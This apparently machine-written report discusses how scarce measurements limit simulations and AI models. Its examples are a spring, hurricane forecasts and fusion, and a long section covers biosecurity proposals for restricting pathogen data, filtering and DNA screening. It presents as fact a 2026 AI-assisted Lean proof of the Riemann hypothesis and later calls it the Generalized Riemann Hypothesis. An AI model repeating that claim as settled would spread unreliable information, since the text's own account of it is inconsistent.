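A model's uncertainty estimate usually comes from its data and built-in assumptions, so it can miss the error caused by a wrong assumption. In the invented spring example, suppose the experimenter leaves out each of the five readings in turn and fits a new line to the other four. The five new lines predict stretches of between 29.8 and 30.0 mm at 150 newtons. The standard 95 percent prediction interval for the original line is wider, from 29.3 to 30.5 mm, but the spring stretches 41 mm.

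The lines agree because they are all based on the assumption that the spring stays elastic, and none of the readings could have contradicted it. The 255 forecasts for Hurricane Lee agreed for much the same reason, since all the models that produced them were trained on data that contained no strong tropical storms.

The National Research Council's committee said that the most difficult part of judging a simulation is dealing with an inadequate model. It warned that if the model is grossly wrong about the science, a careful account of all the other uncertainties may be meaningless.

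People who have measurements can improve on the model's own estimate. In 2012 the outside reviewers of the fusion campaign had seen how far its results fell short of the codes' predictions. Crandall reported that they thought ignition by the end of the year "highly unlikely", and it did not happen.

Confidence estimates are sometimes useful. Those for protein structures have been reliable in the CASP contests, where most targets have relatives in the public archive. AI weather ensembles also estimate the risk of record heat well overall. But Van Velthoven and colleagues found that an ensemble could outperform a conventional one on extremes and still overestimate or underestimate the overall probability of records. Users therefore need to check the stated probabilities against actual outcomes before relying on them.

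### Why an archive matters

A group with an archive of measurements can do more with a simulation than a group without one, even if both run the same code on the same computer. It can reject versions that contradict the measurements, adjust the parameters, and see how much results vary between repeats of an experiment. It can also run a blind test by hiding some results from its own modelers. Outsiders can only compare the simulation with public data. If two versions agree on the public cases but disagree on the secret ones, outsiders can't tell which is right.

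The drug companies had this advantage when they retrained a public model on their private structures. They were also the only ones who could find out how badly the public model did on those structures.

Weather researchers have an archive that includes strong storms, which improves their forecasts. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on global weather data and a worldwide database of past cyclones. On cyclones from 2023 to 2025, it had an average advantage of a day or more over the leading operational models, meaning its four-day forecasts were about as accurate as their three-day ones. Its input data was much coarser than what regional models use, so finer detail doesn't explain the improvement.

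Even the owners of large archives of past results keep experimenting, because those results cover only what has already been tried. *Collaboration achieves fusion ignition* (Gibson, 2025) reports that a team led by Los Alamos achieved ignition at the Livermore laser, which the laboratory uses to create extreme conditions for stewardship research.

### How far eight cases can go

Eight cases are very few for testing five conditions, and because the conditions come from those same cases, the exercise is closer to calibration than to validation. The cases also aren't fully independent, since Livermore scientists worked on both stockpile stewardship and laser fusion.

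Some of the individual results rest on just as little evidence. The 1988 joint experiment involved two explosions, and the 2022 fusion forecast concerned one shot. Kustowski and colleagues said only that later shots "begin to form a validation set".

The AI evidence also goes out of date quickly. FourCastNet is an early weather model, and Van Velthoven and colleagues warn against assuming that newer ensembles share the failures reported for models that make a single forecast. But their own comparison is uneven, because one ensemble was trained on data up to 2021 and another only up to 2018, so a record set in 2022 was not equally far outside the training data of each.

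Secrecy could bias the table in either direction. A company that can predict a rival's unpublished results has little reason to announce it, and a government may keep quiet about a simulation that worked. If there are many hidden successes, the five conditions look stricter than they are. Organisations also hide failures, which would make simulation look better than it is. The public record doesn't show whether hidden successes or hidden failures are more common.

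### Answers that a computer can check

People can check a mathematical proof without access to a private archive. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was found with Anthropic's AI model Claude and consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

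The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day and explained how volunteers had checked it. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

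In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes his own run of the proof check on university computers and provides the scripts so that anyone can repeat it. One independent checker went through 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results and found no errors. The computers confirmed the proof before Rubinstein had finished writing an explanation for human readers. His draft of 22 November still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

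In such a field, the computation is the experiment. An AI system can propose a step, have a computer check it, and try again as often as needed, whereas fusion scientists have to wait for the next laser shot. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) says this kind of checking is why researchers can trust AI-generated proofs.

Much software has the same advantage. You can run a program to see what it does, or prove that it meets a specification. Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, lists a framework for verifying software among its recent projects. But if the program controls a machine, the specification has to describe the machine correctly, and a proof about the program can't show that it does.

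The same gap exists between a mathematical proof and the behavior of the real spring. Lean could easily check the theorem that if stretch = 0.06 + 0.199 × load, then a load of 150 newtons produces a stretch of 29.9 mm. The theorem is true, but the real spring stretches 41 mm because the formula does not hold at that load. In simulation terms, Lean can verify the calculation but cannot validate the model.

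Somebody settled the Riemann hypothesis by finding an argument from the axioms and definitions alone. The five readings from the spring don't contain enough information to determine the spring's elastic limit, however well an AI system reasons about them, so somebody would still have to test a piece of the wire.

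## Scarce data as a brake on dangerous capabilities

AI models need measurements to predict what a virus will do. According to *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biosecurity (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a small number of laboratories hold most of the data on pathogens. Some researchers therefore want to restrict access to the most sensitive data. They argue that this would slow misuse even as AI models improve, because a better model would still predict badly without the right measurements.

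Jassi Pannu, a doctor who studies biosecurity at Johns Hopkins University, warned a committee of Congress that anyone can download unprotected data anonymously and train a model on them, and that nobody can take the data back (*Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, 2025). Computing power and coding help are now easy to get, but new biological measurements still take money and expertise.

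Scarce data can slow the development of dangerous capabilities only if a model can't infer the missing results from the data that remain and people who might misuse those results can't obtain or measure them some other way.

### The National Academies' doubts

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) agrees that missing data limit what biological AI can do. The Academies, which advise the US government on science, contrast biology with chess and Go, where a program can improve without new data because it knows all the rules. The rules of the relevant biology are mostly unknown, so AI tools will probably still need large datasets. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of the report's chapter on data, adds that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

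But the Academies doubted that broad restrictions would help. Researchers usually can't tell which features of the training data lead a neural network to a particular prediction, so they can't pick out in advance the few data points whose removal would prevent a harmful prediction but leave a related, useful one intact. The main alternative is removing large amounts of data, which the Academies thought more likely to hinder research. They recommended producing more public data for AI.

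Later filtering experiments resolve part of this objection. When Maiwald and colleagues removed particular groups of viruses from the training data, their models became worse mainly on those groups, so a developer can target a category without knowing which data points matter. The experiments don't resolve the rest, because a model that predicts badly for a group of viruses is also less useful for designing vaccines against that group.

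Filtering also leaves the data available to anyone who could already get them. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes filtering as effective and selective but not necessarily durable, since people can train a published model further. Pannu and others therefore want access to the data to be controlled.

### Biosecurity data levels

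Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five Biosecurity Data Levels in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. They first presented the levels at an AI conference in late 2025, and *Science* published a version of the proposal in February 2026 as *Biological data governance in an age of AI*. The nine authors include a law professor, biologists and statisticians from universities and from RAND, an American research organisation.

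More than 100 researchers endorsed an earlier, more general appeal for data controls, which the *Science* article expands on. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* incorrectly reported that they had endorsed the framework.

Almost all biological data would be at level 0, with no restrictions. The other four levels would cover certain new data on pathogens, depending on how much the data could help a model predict or design more dangerous pathogens. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, the introduction to a podcast interview with Pannu, says the restrictions would affect an estimated 1 percent of biological data.

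The table combines Bloomfield and colleagues' scheme with Sherwood-Randall and colleagues' account of the *Science* version.

| Level | Who could use the data | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anyone | None required |
| 1 | Registered users | Records of access, limits on bulk downloads |
| 2 | Users with a verified identity and institution | The above, plus security keys and watermarks in the data |
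| 3 | Users with approval for a particular project | The above, plus analysis inside a secure computer system |
| 4 | Users who pass further screening | The above, plus government review of results and strict control of trained models |

At the higher levels, researchers would send their programs to the secure system instead of downloading the data, and only checked results would leave it. Health researchers in England already work with patients' records this way. For the most hazardous data, the trained model would also stay inside the system, because a model can carry much of the value of its training data. AlphaFold, for instance, has predicted hundreds of millions of protein structures, far more than it learned from.

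Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. The National Institutes of Health, which has run much of the existing oversight, is also the main funder of the research. Its committees can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and their decisions are hard to appeal. The new board would have deadlines and an appeals process, and its rules would cover private companies as well as government-funded scientists.

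The paper also calls for clear rules. It criticises earlier policies for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", but its own definitions of the levels use the same phrase. It acknowledges that the definitions need more work before anyone can apply them objectively.

A larger, scientific uncertainty is whether a model needs data closely related to an ability in order to acquire it. The scheme assumes that it does, and in particular that measurements of how a virus behaves provide information that its genetic sequence can't. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that several models already predict some properties of viruses from sequences alone, and write that the framework will need revision if models can generalise well enough from such data.

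The filtering experiments are only indirect evidence on this point, because they mostly tested removing sequences rather than laboratory measurements. Some of the evidence also comes from people who helped write the policy proposal, namely Maiwald, who led the largest filtering study, and Pannu, a co-author of the Evo 2 paper.

### Costs, enforcement and data already public

The early response to COVID-19 shows what kind of work data restrictions might hinder. Scientists published the first genome of the virus on 10 January 2020, and within weeks laboratories around the world were studying how it entered human cells. Vaccine designers at Moderna and BioNTech used the results before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, points out that the proposed levels might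 have restricted much of this work.

Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions during a serious outbreak. But in January 2020, a panel of experts would have had to decide before anyone knew how serious COVID-19 would be. The blog post's author supports the proposal in general but wants an exception that doesn't require lengthy deliberation. An automatic exception for any newly discovered human disease would be faster, but it would also release data on some viruses that never spread widely.

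RAND called for similar controls in August 2026. In *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, Owens (2026) reports that lead author Steph Guerra was more worried about open data from universities than about drug companies' data, which are mostly private already. Guerra wants large public projects to produce more data for curing diseases, with the most sensitive datasets reserved for legitimate scientists. Owens notes that restricting public data could still slow science.

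Enforcement would be difficult because researchers no longer depend on journals to publish their work. Gitter, a scientist quoted in another National Academies publication, said that many developers of biological AI tools "don't care about publications" and post models and results online, so a journal's refusal to print sensitive data would not stop them. American rules also would not bind laboratories abroad. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore say the scheme can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts a similar one.

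The proposal also doesn't restrict data that is already public. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, explains that the US programme for the most dangerous pathogens controls who may possess them but not who may read their genetic sequences, many of which are in public databases. The proposed controls can therefore help only to the extent that future measurements reveal much more than past ones. That is plausible, since laboratories are collecting far more detailed data than before, but nobody has measured how much difference the extra detail makes.

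### Government decisions and the Genesis Mission

In August 2026 the United States still had no federal framework for judging the risks of biological training data, according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues. They recommended common risk levels for datasets, and a law requiring AI developers to disclose which kinds of biological data they use.

Two months earlier, members of both parties had introduced the Web of Biological Data Act. *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026), from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, presents the bill mainly as a way to give American researchers easier access to good data. Pannu had told Congress in December 2025 that such legislation, then under discussion, included graded access to prevent misuse.

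A new American policy on dangerous pathogens restricts federally funded experiments rather than data. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation find the policy's wording vague. In Britain, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments for using AI to protect the country against biological threats.

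The United States had already restricted data indirectly. In January 2025 it imposed export controls on some advanced laboratory instruments to limit the datasets rival countries could produce with them. The Trump administration kept these controls.

The Genesis Mission is bringing federal scientific datasets together to train AI. The executive order that created it in November 2025 tells the Department of Energy to follow existing rules on classification, privacy, intellectual property and export control. Those rules protect nuclear secrets and patients' records, but most pathogen data are not classified, so the rules do little to protect them.

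Judd, a policy fellow at the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, writes that agencies are already mobilising biological data for the mission without coordinated governance. He warns that combining datasets can create risks that none of them poses alone. He proposes a pilot programme, run by the national laboratories, in which most data would stay open and researchers would analyse sensitive data on secure computers.

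His template is the NIH's All of Us programme, which holds health data on more than 750,000 people and doesn't let researchers download individual records. Researchers also can't take a model trained on those data out of the system, which the National Academies found to be a drawback for AI. A regulator might want that restriction for pathogen data, but it would make many legitimate models harder to share.

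### Secret from creation

US law is much stricter about nuclear weapons information than about biological information. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out that no such rule applies to biology, so the output of a biological AI model is not "born" classified.

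In 1979 the government tried to enforce the nuclear rule against *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine. The freelance journalist Howard Morland had written an article about the hydrogen bomb and said he had used only unclassified sources, including interviews. The government argued that his conclusions could be Restricted Data even if every source was public. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, temporarily barred the magazine from publishing the article.

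The government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper printed another private researcher's letter on the same subject. *The Progressive* published the article in November. No appeals court ruled on whether the constitutional right to free speech protects conclusions that a private citizen draws from public sources.

The case doesn't prove that a determined reader can always defeat secrecy, as is sometimes claimed. Morland couldn't test his conclusions, and a written explanation of how something works doesn't give engineers the measurements they need to build it. But the government's lawsuit suggested that he had got something right, which is confirmation an outsider normally can't get.

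An AI model trained on public text could revive the dispute. The Act's definition refers to "all data" on the listed subjects and doesn't mention who or what produced them, so read literally, it would cover a model's answers. Lawyers have argued since 1979 about whether the courts would uphold the rule against people who use only public sources, and the *Progressive* case ended without a final ruling that could apply to AI. In practice, developers without access to the secrets also can't tell which of a model's answers are correct.

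Extending the nuclear rule to biology would be hard to justify, since it would cover much of ordinary medicine. Bloomfield and colleagues say that the importance of free expression should make governments wary of restricting data at all. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also consider making AI developers pay for harm that their models help to cause. They regard this liability as a backstop, because it applies only after the harm occurs.

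### How the brake could weaken

Better prediction would make restricted data less valuable. Data that nobody thought to restrict can serve as a substitute, as data on storms from another ocean did for the weather models. Pannu told Axios that experts have repeatedly failed to predict what AI will be able to do.

Companies that lack biological data increasingly train models on data generated by other AI models. This can help a model make better use of what scientists already know, but it can't reliably supply an effect that nobody has measured and that the generating model never learned. A surrogate model trained on a simulator's output can't correct the simulator's physics for the same reason.

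A leak would weaken the brake immediately, and permanently if copies spread. Keeping data on a secure system lowers the risk, but someone with legitimate access could still steal them. A test ban is less vulnerable to leaks because it stops the data from being produced.

Finally, someone else could repeat the withheld measurements. Suppose a paint company has tested how quickly 10,000 recipes fade in sunlight and keeps the results secret. A rival could repeat all the tests, or test 2,000 well-chosen recipes and use a model to predict the rest.

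| What the rival tests | By hand, 10 tests a week | With robots, 500 tests a week |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 recipes | 19 years | 20 weeks |
| 2,000 recipes, with a model predicting the others | Nearly 4 years | 4 weeks |

If each sample has to spend eight weeks in the sun, the rival needs eight more weeks in every case, because robots can run many tests at once but can't make paint fade faster. Even so, the secret now protects the company for about 12 weeks instead of 19 years. The prediction step works only if the 2,000 recipes are similar enough to the other 8,000.

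Laboratories of this kind are starting to appear in ordinary science. According to Pannu's testimony, Google DeepMind has agreed with the British government to set up an automated laboratory, and Ginkgo Bioworks won a $47 million US contract to build one for research on microbes. Researchers can also run experiments remotely on rented machines in "cloud laboratories". Pannu cites a test in which the best language models outperformed most human experts on tasks that included managing robotic equipment.

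*A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, predicts that AI will increase the speed and volume of biological work and the number of people who attempt it, including some hobbyists and small laboratories outside the usual safety rules. As experiments become cheaper, limits on data will matter less relative to limits on who can run experiments.

### Materials, equipment and skill

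A biological design can cause harm only once somebody makes it. Most laboratories buy the DNA they need from specialised companies, and more than 30 of the leading suppliers have agreed to check their customers and the sequences they order. The checks are voluntary, so suppliers that carry them out can lose business to those that don't. NSCEB (2026) reports that 69 AI and national security leaders, including the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have asked Congress to make the checks compulsory.

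The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) recommends extending such screening to cloud laboratories and benchtop DNA synthesizers. It warns that screening has gaps that no single measure can close. Controls on materials have one advantage over controls on data, because a supplier can still refuse later orders after filling one, whereas a single leak is enough to defeat controls on a dataset.

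Practical skill is another barrier, and researchers have tested whether AI lowers it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. Both groups then attempted a set of biology tasks in a real laboratory.

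About 5 percent of the group with AI and 7 percent of the other group completed the core tasks, so AI made no significant difference. But so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had raised the success rate from 7 to 13 percent, the trial would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting it. The group with AI also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though that could have been chance. The models tested are now well over a year old, so the result is a poor guide to current ones.

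Some doubt that technical barriers have prevented biological attacks. CGSR (2026), the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore, reported after a workshop that these barriers "seem low" and that the near absence of biological attacks has no good explanation. It suggested that the taboo against such weapons may be stronger than people assume, or that attackers may expect other weapons to work better. The novice trial suggests that the barriers are still considerable for beginners, since only nine of the 153 finished the core tasks in a laboratory the researchers provided. The trial didn't test trained biologists, for whom practical skill is much less of an obstacle.
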